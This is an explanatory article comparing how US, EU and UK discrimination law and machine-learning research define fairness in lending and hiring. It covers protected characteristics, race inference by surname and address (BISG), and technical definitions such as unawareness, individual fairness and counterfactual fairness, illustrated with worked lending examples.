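# Legal and technical conceptions of fairness in algorithmic decisions, and where they diverge

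## How law and machine learning each ask whether a decision is fair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that computer models make or shape, such as whom to lend to or whom to interview, treat groups of people fairly. Both lawyers and machine-learning researchers work on it. A lawyer starts with a statute that forbids discrimination in some field and applies a sequence of tests to one decision or practice, with each side having to prove something. A researcher starts with a dataset, counts how often the model accepted and rejected members of each group and how often it was right about them, and compares the counts. Because the two professions share many terms, it is easy to miss how differently they use them.

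### From data to a decision

An algorithm need not involve a computer. Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, gives the example of a mortgage lender that lends only to people with credit scores above 700. Any flaw in that rule is the same whether a clerk or a machine applies it. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning at the centre of this debate, a program derives the rule from records of past cases instead of a person writing it. The program finds patterns that connect what the lender knew about each borrower (income, total debt, ZIP code) with how the loan ended. The resulting model can estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay.

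That estimate is the score. To turn it into a decision, someone at the lender must also choose a cut-off, the score an applicant needs to get the loan. The choice depends on how much the lender fears losses and how much it wants the business. Two lenders with the same model and different cut-offs will refuse different people, so a complaint about a refusal may concern the score, the cut-off or both.

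The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For a loan, it is usually whether the borrower repaid, which seems a plain fact, though a lender has it only for people it chose to lend to. Labels in hiring are less reliable. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a CV-screening model that Amazon was developing in 2017 and, by its own account, never used. The model marked applicants down for words that revealed their gender, such as the name of a women's college. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and two possible explanations for this would produce much the same data. One is that past hiring decisions were a poor measure of who would do the job well, so the model learned managers' preferences along with applicants' abilities. The other is that women had been discouraged long before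 they applied, so fewer suitable candidates reached the company.

A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. If 80 of every 100 people in a group repay their loans, its base rate of repayment is 80%. Base rates often differ between groups, but measured rates depend on the labels used to record the outcome. A label that understates one group's ability will also understate its base rate.

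### How a discrimination claim works

Discrimination statutes cover particular fields, so a person can challenge a model as unfair only if the complaint falls within one of them. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, give the example of Facebook. After journalists reported that its advertising tools let advertisers exclude users by their supposed ethnic affinity, the company faced class actions and charges from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, but these covered only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. Facebook restricted demographic targeting for those advertisements and left it in place for others.

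The statute also determines who may complain and against whom. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US employment statute, an individual, the Attorney General or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, may complain. The complaint may be against an employer with at least fifteen employees, an employment agency or a union. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* applies to anyone who regularly extends credit. A creditor who breaks its rules is liable for the applicant's actual losses, and applicants may sue alone or as a class.

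*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US civil enforcement actions over algorithms, which together took all of these routes. In June 2022, for instance, the Department of Justice announced a settlement with Meta over the system that chose who saw housing advertisements on Facebook. The penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, alleging that its tenant-screening program disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that case also settled. Because settlements end disputes without a ruling on the merits, cases like these give other companies little guidance on what a court would have decided.

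In court, the burden of proof moves between the parties. In *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a common sequence for a US job applicant who suspects intentional discrimination but has only circumstantial evidence. The applicant must first show that they belong to a protected class, were qualified for the job and were rejected, and that the employer then kept the position open or gave it to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext.

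EU law is more favourable to the claimant at the last stage. As Weerts and colleagues explain, once a claimant brings enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, who must prove that no discrimination occurred. Statistics can help to raise the presumption but are not required. This difference in the burden of proof matters when the reason for a refusal lies inside a model that the applicant has never seen. National courts hear these claims and can refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which individuals cannot approach directly.

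### The main statutes and the two kinds of discrimination

Besides Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the laws that matter most for hiring and lending are the US Fair Housing Act, four EU equality directives and the UK's *Equality Act 2010*.

| Law | What it covers | Characteristics it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, 1964 (US) | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
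| Fair Housing Act, 1968 (US) | Sale, rental, advertising and financing of housing | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, family status |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 (US) | Every aspect of a credit transaction | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance |
| Equality directives, 2000 to 2006 (EU) | Employment; goods and services | In employment: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation. In goods and services: racial or ethnic origin, sex |
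| Equality Act, 2010 (UK) | Employment, services, housing, education | Nine, among them age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation |

These laws overlap in places, so a US mortgage lender must comply with both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They also leave gaps. A borrower who is denied a loan because of age has a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not under the EU directives. The directives set minimums that member states must write into their own law, but a state may go further.

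Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. The nearest US concept is disparate treatment, which, unlike direct discrimination, requires an intent to discriminate.

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The nearest US concept is disparate impact, which courts assess with a three-step effects test.

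A police force that rejected women because of their sex would discriminate directly. A minimum height of 1.70 metres, the rule in a case that reached the Court of Justice, applies to everybody but excludes most women. The EU and UK definitions of indirect discrimination cover a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", and a lender's cut-off easily fits that wording.

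Whether US credit law forbids anything beyond disparate treatment is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, announced on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* that a rule of April 22, 2026 had removed the effects test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that two organisations sued on October 29 to stop it.

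### Legal words in technical papers

Machine learning researchers took much of their fairness vocabulary from US statutes and court decisions, and Xiang and Raji argue that the meanings changed in the process. The clearest example is "discrimination", which in the technical papers they cite means an unjust correlation between a protected attribute and some measured quantity, such as outcomes or errors. One well-known 2016 paper describes how to "optimally adjust any learned predictor so as to remove discrimination". US statutes define discrimination field by field, mainly through motive, intent and causation, and adjusting a predictor's outputs does not change the motives of the people who commissioned it.

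In technical usage, disparate treatment came to mean using a protected attribute as an input, whereas a US court asks whether an intent to discriminate motivated the decision. Disparate impact came to mean any difference in outcomes between groups. In court, such a difference is only the first step in a case, and a defendant who can justify it may still win. Procedural fairness lost more of its legal meaning than either of these terms. Researchers have applied it to the choice of input features, while to lawyers it concerns the institutions around a decision, including whether the person affected can contest it.

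Technical research and the law diverge partly over whom discrimination law protects. Technical papers often describe protected classes as minority or marginalised groups, but US law protects people of every race and sex alike, and white men brought several of its landmark cases. Xiang and Raji advise researchers to consider whether they would accept their own definition of fairness if members of a majority used it to sue over help for a minority. They also find that technical researchers have adopted one purpose of discrimination law, keeping protected traits out of decisions, but have written little about a rival purpose, dismantling hierarchies between groups even if that requires unequal treatment.

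In a blog post for the research organisation Partnership on AI, *Legal and Technical Definitions around Algorithmic Fairness Must Align*, Xiang warns that courts could find a biased model lawful and then find the attempt to repair it discriminatory.

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, a short workshop paper, uses examples to show that these usages exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Chien and colleagues describe the same simplifications six years later, though they rely partly on Xiang and Raji. The criticism is also about American law. In the EU, explicitly basing a decision on a protected characteristic is ordinarily direct discrimination, with no need to prove a bad motive, so the technical shorthand is much closer to the legal meaning there.

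Xiang and Raji claim that disparate treatment may not apply to the non-human parts of a system, since an algorithm cannot have intentions. This claim has limited reach because the defendant in a lawsuit is the employer or the lender, and people there, who can have intentions, chose the data and the cut-off.

### Whether the law can supply a measure

Engineers can also find legal standards too imprecise to apply. An engineer who wants to comply needs to know how large a difference between groups is too large, but Weerts and colleagues predict that a lawyer will usually answer with some version of "it depends". They find that the Court of Justice uses statistics inconsistently and often doesn't state its thresholds. Past judgments also can't settle in advance whether a practice is proportionate, because there are few cases and they differ too much from one another.

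Xiang and Raji share part of this worry. They point out that bias should in principle be easier to measure in a model than in a human decision-maker, but legal limits on collecting and using demographic data make it hard to measure. They also cite a rule that the US housing department proposed in 2019, which would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close substitutes. Statistically, leaving those variables out does not show that the algorithm played no part in causing a disparity. Investigators also lack tools for measuring bias. From the 15 enforcement actions they reviewed, Chien and colleagues identified five problems that research could help with, including how to quantify disparate impact and what to do when nobody has recorded which group people belong to.

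Nachbar treats discrimination law as a side constraint that rules out certain ways of pursuing a goal such as profitable lending. In his view it sets no quantity called fairness to maximise, so he would not count the missing number as a defect. Title VII gives this view some support, since it does not require employers to prefer members of a group because of a numerical imbalance in the workforce. But Nachbar also calls disparate outcomes "generally legally irrelevant", which is too strong for employment. The same statute lets a claimant challenge a practice that causes a disparate impact, and requires the employer to justify it.

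His account explains why no court will give an engineer a formula to optimise. It is less helpful to a company that has found a gap between groups in its model's results and must decide, before anyone sues, whether to launch the model. The company must still stay within the legal constraint, so it has reason to ask where that constraint lies.

### A lending example

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic. If everyone got a loan, 800 people in A and 600 in B would repay, so the base rates of repayment are 80% and 60%.

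The lender's model gives each applicant a high or a low score. In both groups, applicants with a high score have a 90% chance of repaying and those with a low score have a 40% chance. In group A, 800 people score high and 200 score low. In group B, 400 score high and 600 score low. The lender approves everyone with a high score and refuses everyone else.

Of the 800 high scorers in A, 720 (90%) would repay and 80 would default. Of the 200 low scorers, 80 (40%) would repay and 120 would default, so the group has 800 repayers in total. At the same rates, B's 400 high scorers include 360 repayers and 40 defaulters, and its 600 low scorers include 240 repayers and 360 defaulters, for a total of 600 repayers.

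| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 360 | 40 | 240 | 360 | 1,000 |

Researchers can compute nearly all of their usual fairness measures from these eight counts. The counts don't show why the lender adopted this score, what business purpose the cut-off serves, or whether another model would have worked as well with a smaller difference between the groups, all of which a court would want to know.

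The example also simplifies by including outcomes for every applicant. A real lender would see only the two columns for approved applicants, because it learns who defaults by lending to them. It could only estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid (here, 80 in group A and 240 in group B).

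## Protected characteristics: which groups are compared, and how they are recorded

In the lending example, groups A and B differ in an unnamed protected characteristic. A real lender would have to specify the characteristic and find out which group each of its 2,000 applicants belongs to. US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so assigning applicants to groups is often harder than the calculations that follow.

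### The legal lists

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex under Title VII. US credit law adds marital status, age and public-assistance income to Title VII's five grounds. It also protects people who have used their consumer-credit rights in good faith, for instance by disputing an error in a credit report. Neither law lists disability, which separate US statutes cover.

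In the EU, the protected characteristics depend on the field. A company that sells both a CV-screening tool and a credit model must check the first for discrimination on six grounds and the second for discrimination on only two, race and sex, unless national law adds more. The race directive covers the most fields, including education and social protection.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is worded much more broadly than the directives. It forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those in a long list that includes genetic features, language, property and birth. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) discusses EU law alongside Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose list is also open and ends with "or other status". Open wording could help people whom a model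 sorts by traits that legislators did not anticipate. But the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, and the Court of Justice has not used it to add grounds to the directives' lists. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder believed he had lost his job because of his weight. The Court found that EU law has no general ban on obesity discrimination at work, and that obesity could count only if it amounted to a disability.

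The UK's Equality Act adds gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, and pregnancy and maternity to the six grounds that the EU directives protect at work, making a closed list of nine. Similarly named characteristics can cover different people. US law forbids lenders to mark an applicant down for being single, whereas the British Act's protection for marriage and civil partnership covers only people who are married or in a civil partnership, and only at work.

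### Turning a legal ground into data

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a protected ground, which is a legal category, from a sensitive attribute, which is whatever a dataset contains to represent that category. Technical papers often conflate the two. The sensitive attribute may be a guess, or it may be missing. It is usually one column with two values, and when a characteristic has more than two values, researchers often compare one group with everybody else.

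One of the two groups also tends to get the role of victim in advance. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, label the groups "advantaged" (a) and "disadvantaged" (b) and define the demographic disparity as the difference between their average outcomes:

δ = μ(a) − μ(b)

In the lending example, the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so δ is 40 percentage points. That figure depends on the reference group. Compared with all 2,000 applicants, of whom the lender approves 1,200, group B is 20 points behind, because its own refusals lower the average. Comparing Black applicants with all other applicants can also shrink the gap if the others include another group that the lender often refuses. The US impact ratio uses the most favoured group as its reference, which avoids this dilution but can make the result depend on a very small group with an unusually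 high rate.

The categories have changed over time. Since 1966, larger US employers have counted their workers by race, sex and type of job on a yearly form called the EEO-1. The EEOC (2026) traced the changes in a July 2026 proposal to abolish this form and related ones. For nearly a decade, employers reported only four "minority groups" and did not record anyone else's race. People with origins in Southeast Asia belonged to none of the four at first. The agency counted them as white on its forms for state governments and schools in the early 1970s, and as "Asian or Pacific Islander" on the 1978 EEO-1. Broad categories also hide differences within them. An employer that favoured Korean over Indian applicants could report an ordinary figure for Asian workers, even though Title VII forbids discrimination by national origin.

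### Protection for majorities and minorities

The law on race and sex discrimination generally protects members of majority and minority groups alike. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Several federal appeals courts had required majority-group claimants to also show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. According to the ruling, as quoted by the EEOC, Title VII provides "the same protections for every 'individual'", whichever group they belong to.

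*Ames* was about disparate treatment, and the Court did not decide how majority groups fare in disparate-impact claims. For direct claims, though, the ruling exposes a weakness in any audit that raises an alarm only when the group marked "disadvantaged" has the lower rate. If the lender replaced its model with one that favoured group B because of the protected characteristic, such an audit would report no problem while members of A acquired a possible claim. (Positive action, meaning deliberate help for a disadvantaged group, has rules of its own.)

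The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that it does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. US credit rules allow a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant. In the EU and the UK, both younger and older workers can complain of age discrimination, but an employer can justify even direct age discrimination, which it ordinarily cannot do for race.

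Disability law generally protects only disabled people. US law gives no one a claim for being treated worse because they lack a disability, and the UK's Equality Act lets employers treat disabled people more favourably. A yes/no column also records disability poorly, because disabilities differ. A timed online test may shut out a blind applicant but pose no problem for one with diabetes, so the average result for disabled applicants can look fine even when the test excludes some of them. Employers in all three jurisdictions owe a disabled person reasonable adjustments, and whether an adjustment was reasonable depends on that person's needs.

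### Combined characteristics

A Black woman may suffer discrimination that neither Black men nor white women experience. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged seniority-based layoffs at a company that had hired no Black women before 1964. The court noted that General Motors had hired white women before then, and refused to let the claimants combine race and sex discrimination in one claim. Four years later, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, a federal appeals court held that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group.

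European law has been slower to recognise discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. The Court of Justice held in *Parris* (2016) that a pension rule that did not discriminate by age or sexual orientation alone could not discriminate by the two combined. A 2023 directive on equal pay does recognise combinations that include sex. In the UK, section 14 of the Equality Act provides for claims of direct discrimination based on two characteristics together, but governments left it out of force for well over a decade.

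Statistics can hide the same problem. Suppose that half of each group in the lending example are women and that the lender's approvals divide like this:

| | Men approved | Women approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 of 500 (70%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Group B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Both groups | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

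An audit by sex finds no difference, and an audit by group finds a 40-point gap. Only a comparison of all four combinations of sex and group shows that women in B are 60 points behind women in A.

Michael Kearns and colleagues call this kind of concealment fairness gerrymandering. Their remedy, as Grazioso and colleagues describe it, is to require parity for every subgroup defined by a combination of protected attributes. Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. Two sexes, six racial categories, five age bands and two disability statuses make 120 subgroups, so a lender with 2,000 applicants would have an average of about 17 people in each.

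Rates computed from so few people are unreliable. If a lender approves 6 applicants out of 20, the rate is 30%, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 4 points for a group of 500. Testing all 120 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level would also produce around six false alarms, even if the lender treated everyone alike. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by weighting each subgroup's disparity by its size, so a small group can do very badly and hardly affect the result. A company might reasonably accept that when deciding which disparities to investigate first, but if a woman from a small minority sues over her own refusal, the size of her group does not weaken her claim.

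### Who assigns people to a group

For about forty years, the EEOC preferred that employers identify a worker's race by looking. The original EEO-1 instructions discouraged asking workers their race and let employers record the group to which a worker appeared to belong. In 2005 the agency began to prefer self-identification and added a category for two or more races.

Observer judgement and self-identification suit different purposes. An interviewer who dislikes Black applicants reacts to their appearance, so an observer's judgement of race may be closer to the cause of the harm. Self-identification respects people's own account and is the usual benchmark in research, but some people decline to answer, and others may answer differently from one form to the next. If a model has no data on an applicant's appearance or self-identified race, its outputs can vary with race only through other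 data correlated with race.

Consumer lenders often have no record of applicants' race. Rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bar creditors from asking about it in most cases, with an exception for home mortgages, where lenders must report it. Chen and colleagues note a second, narrow exception: a lender may invite applicants to identify their race voluntarily if it uses the answers only to check its own compliance. Most analysts of car loans and credit cards therefore rely on guesses about applicants' race.

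### Inferring race from a name and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the version that its examiners then used. They began by looking up an applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with each name in six racial and ethnic categories. Of people called Smith, for example, 73% reported being non-Hispanic white. They then located the address, usually within a small census area, and calculated what fraction of each group's total adult population lived there. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

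P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all the groups. As an invented example with only two groups, suppose that 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 30% are Black, and that the area contains 0.001% of the country's white adults and 0.01% of its Black adults. The white weight is 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 and the Black weight is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.003 ÷ 0.0037, or about 81%, compared with 30% based on the surname alone.

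The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this isn't quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The sources also have gaps, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

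The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications, for which it had the applicants' reported race. It had to drop 12% of its sample, nearly all because the surname was not on the list, which left 190,435 applications. In 95% of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. For Native American and multiracial applicants, the equivalent figure was 68%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

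### How wrong guesses distort a gap

A method that sorts people well on average can still give a poor estimate of the gap between groups, depending largely on how the analyst uses the probabilities. Some analysts set a threshold, such as 80%, and count only people above it as members of the group. In the CFPB's sample, an 80% threshold counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. The agency instead used the probabilities as weights, and its total was only 4% above the reported number.

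Thresholds can also exaggerate a gap. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and refuses everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everybody to their neighbourhood's majority group will see only approvals in group a and only refusals in group b, and will measure a gap of 100 points.

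Weighting by probability gives the right answer in that example because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their race. It fails when a lender treats neighbours differently by race, which is what an investigator hopes to catch. If a neighbourhood had equal numbers of people from groups a and b, a lender could approve everyone in a and refuse everyone in b. An analyst who knew only their addresses would give each person a 50% chance of belonging to either group, and so would measure no gap in approval rates.

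Studies with real data have found errors in both directions. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%. Earlier studies of mortgages, which Xin and colleagues review, tended to find that BISG overstated gaps.

Inferring race can overstate some gaps and understate others, as Xin and colleagues' own test shows. They used a variant of BISG that adds first names to infer the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated it. The method labelled only 65% of the Black voters as Black and 32% as white. Such errors mix the groups, which pulls measured gaps towards zero. But the errors also followed the racial make-up of each area, which was related to car-insurance prices. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when measured with stated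 race and $3.42 higher with inferred race, while the gap for Asian voters fell from $2.04 to $1.77. The premiums were averages by ZIP code, age and sex, not individual quotes, so errors tied to location probably mattered more than they would for prices that also reflect a driver's record.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that when race is inferred only from proxies, the data generally fit a range of possible gaps between groups, and a better formula cannot fully remove this uncertainty. BISG is therefore a reasonable way to choose which loan portfolios to examine more closely, but it is weak evidence for a precise figure that might decide liability. Its role in a $98 million case against the car lender Ally in 2013 drew heavy criticism. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that lenders'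 methods of testing for discrimination vary widely.

### Permission to hold the data

European companies face a different obstacle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies can't easily avoid the restriction by inferring these traits, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing a sensitive trait also count as sensitive. Sex and age are not special categories, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, so a bank can test for gaps between the sexes or age groups under the ordinary privacy rules.

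The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, in force since July 2026, opens a limited route for the rest. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
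- Only authorised people can reach the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

An earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to companies that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI, because these can also cause discrimination. The extension does not require anyone to test, and some of the safeguards may make testing harder. A lender that deletes its data after correcting a gap once will struggle to check whether the gap has returned. The ban on access by other parties is also hard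 to reconcile with a proposal, favoured by Xin and colleagues, for a trusted intermediary to hold the demographic data and run the tests. UK law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process several kinds of sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment, though not to make decisions about particular individuals.

US employment policy has moved towards recording less demographic data. In its July proposal, the EEOC argued that filing the EEO-1 and similar reports leads employers to see people as members of arbitrary groups, and may tempt them to discriminate to fix an imbalance. It also doubted that the Constitution allows the government to make companies that face no allegation classify their workers by race. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for spotting patterns of discrimination (Olson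 and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). On December 8 the commission voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

The EEOC can still demand demographic data when it investigates an employer. That power helps less with automated hiring, because rejected applicants seldom have enough information to file the complaint that would start an investigation. But the EEO-1 was never much use for measuring a hiring model directly, because it counted the people a company employed, and calculating a selection rate also requires the race and sex of rejected applicants.

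## Direct discrimination: using a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant from group B, who suspects that the reason was the characteristic separating B from A. A claim of direct discrimination depends on the reason for the refusal, and the eight counts in the lending example don't show that reason. A model that used only income and debts could produce those counts, and so could one that deducted points from everybody in group B.

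### The legal tests

In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh. The pool was free for anyone over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James swam free and Mr James paid 75p. The council wanted to help people living on pensions and had nothing against men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found direct discrimination, by three votes to two. The majority asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and concluded that he would not, because a woman of 61 could swim free.

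Under the Equality Act, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than it treats or would treat others because of a protected characteristic. The EU directives compare the claimant with a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation. Neither system requires a bad motive, and the characteristic need not be the main reason for the treatment. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reads the case law to mean that a significant influence on the outcome is enough.

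A defendant can rarely justify direct discrimination. The exceptions are narrow, such as a genuine occupational requirement or, for age, a proportionate policy. The British judge Lady Hale wrote of one directly discriminatory policy, "However justifiable it might have been, the law admits of no defence". Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote this remark to correct a common assumption among researchers that a good business reason can excuse any disparity.

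A US court asks whether the employer or lender acted because of the characteristic. It usually looks for intent, which doesn't have to involve hostility. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that a policy which explicitly sorts workers by sex is disparate treatment, even if its purpose is benign. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can also establish discrimination by showing that the characteristic was one motivating factor among several.

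A hiring model with a column for sex that lowers women's scores is therefore likely to be unlawful in all three jurisdictions. The law differs more when the model has no such column. A US claimant must generally show that somebody chose a criterion because of its connection with the protected group. In the EU and the UK, a claimant can sometimes win by showing that the connection is close enough, regardless of intent.

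### Leaving the characteristic out

The simplest technical definition of fairness is unawareness, which means that the model doesn't use the characteristic. If x stands for everything else the lender knows about an applicant, and a and a′ are any two values of the characteristic, the score f must satisfy

f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

This comes close to the US rule against explicit classification. Some technical work counts only the explicit use of a protected characteristic as direct discrimination. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, for instance, says that direct discrimination occurs when a system explicitly takes attributes such as gender and race as features. By that definition the Eastleigh council did not directly discriminate, since its rule mentioned only pension age. A lender who practises redlining, refusing certain neighbourhoods to avoid their Black residents, also satisfies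 unawareness, even though US courts would call that disparate treatment.

In other respects unawareness is stricter than the law. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the UK has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, only on treating people worse because of it. An employer can hardly make adjustments for a disabled applicant without knowing about the disability. (Giving a group its own cut-off in order to help it is another matter, and in the US it runs into *Ricci v. DeStefano*.)

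### Treating similar people similarly

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Their condition for any two applicants x and y is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible decision for applicant x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d measures how much the two applicants differ for the purpose at hand. If d is 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule, because an applicant just above it is certain to get the loan and a nearly identical one just below it is certain not to. A lender could comply by making decisions near the cut-off partly random, but it might find that hard to explain to customers.

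The similarity measure corresponds to the legal question of who is in a comparable situation, and most of the difficulty is in defining it. If d counts a career break as a serious difference, a model can treat many women worse than men and still satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues assumed that someone, perhaps a regulator, would supply the measure. Courts supply part of it by ruling out some differences. The Eastleigh council could not argue that Mr James and his wife were in different situations because only she had reached pension age, since pension age depended on sex.

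Individual fairness also rules out some decisions that discrimination law allows. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Two people who differ only in their phones are equally good risks, so any sensible d between them would be close to zero and the lender would fail the test. In the UK the refusal would be lawful, because income and spending habits are not protected characteristics.

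### Changing the characteristic in a causal model

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision is fair to an individual under this definition if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

where Ŷ(a) is the decision for this applicant with the characteristic as it is, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision for the same applicant with the characteristic changed. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model that specifies what the characteristic affects and by how much.

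Changing the characteristic in a causal model also changes whatever the characteristic affects. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with less than six years in their current job, and discrimination by employers shortens the time that everyone in group B has spent in their job by two years. The lender refuses an applicant from B who has five years. Changing only the recorded group would leave the five years, and therefore the refusal, in place. In the causal model, however, the same person in group A would have had seven years and got the loan. The lender's rule is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though the lender never looked at the group.

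Of the three definitions, this one is closest to the "but for" question in *James*. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of an algorithm that ranked food-delivery riders and was challenged in court, notes that the court's definition of direct discrimination closely matched the technical one, and that the judge relied on a decree allowing hypothetical comparisons.

Counterfactual fairness still does not match the legal test for direct discrimination exactly. A court would probably treat the job-tenure rule as indirect discrimination, because the lender applied a neutral criterion and other people caused the difference in tenure. The lender could then try to justify the rule. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, because it counts every route by which the characteristic affects the decision. Researchers have developed versions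 that count only some routes, but someone has to choose which ones.

Courts also sometimes reject a claim that passes the "but for" test. In *B v A*, a British case that Weerts and colleagues discuss, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex. The tribunal found that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

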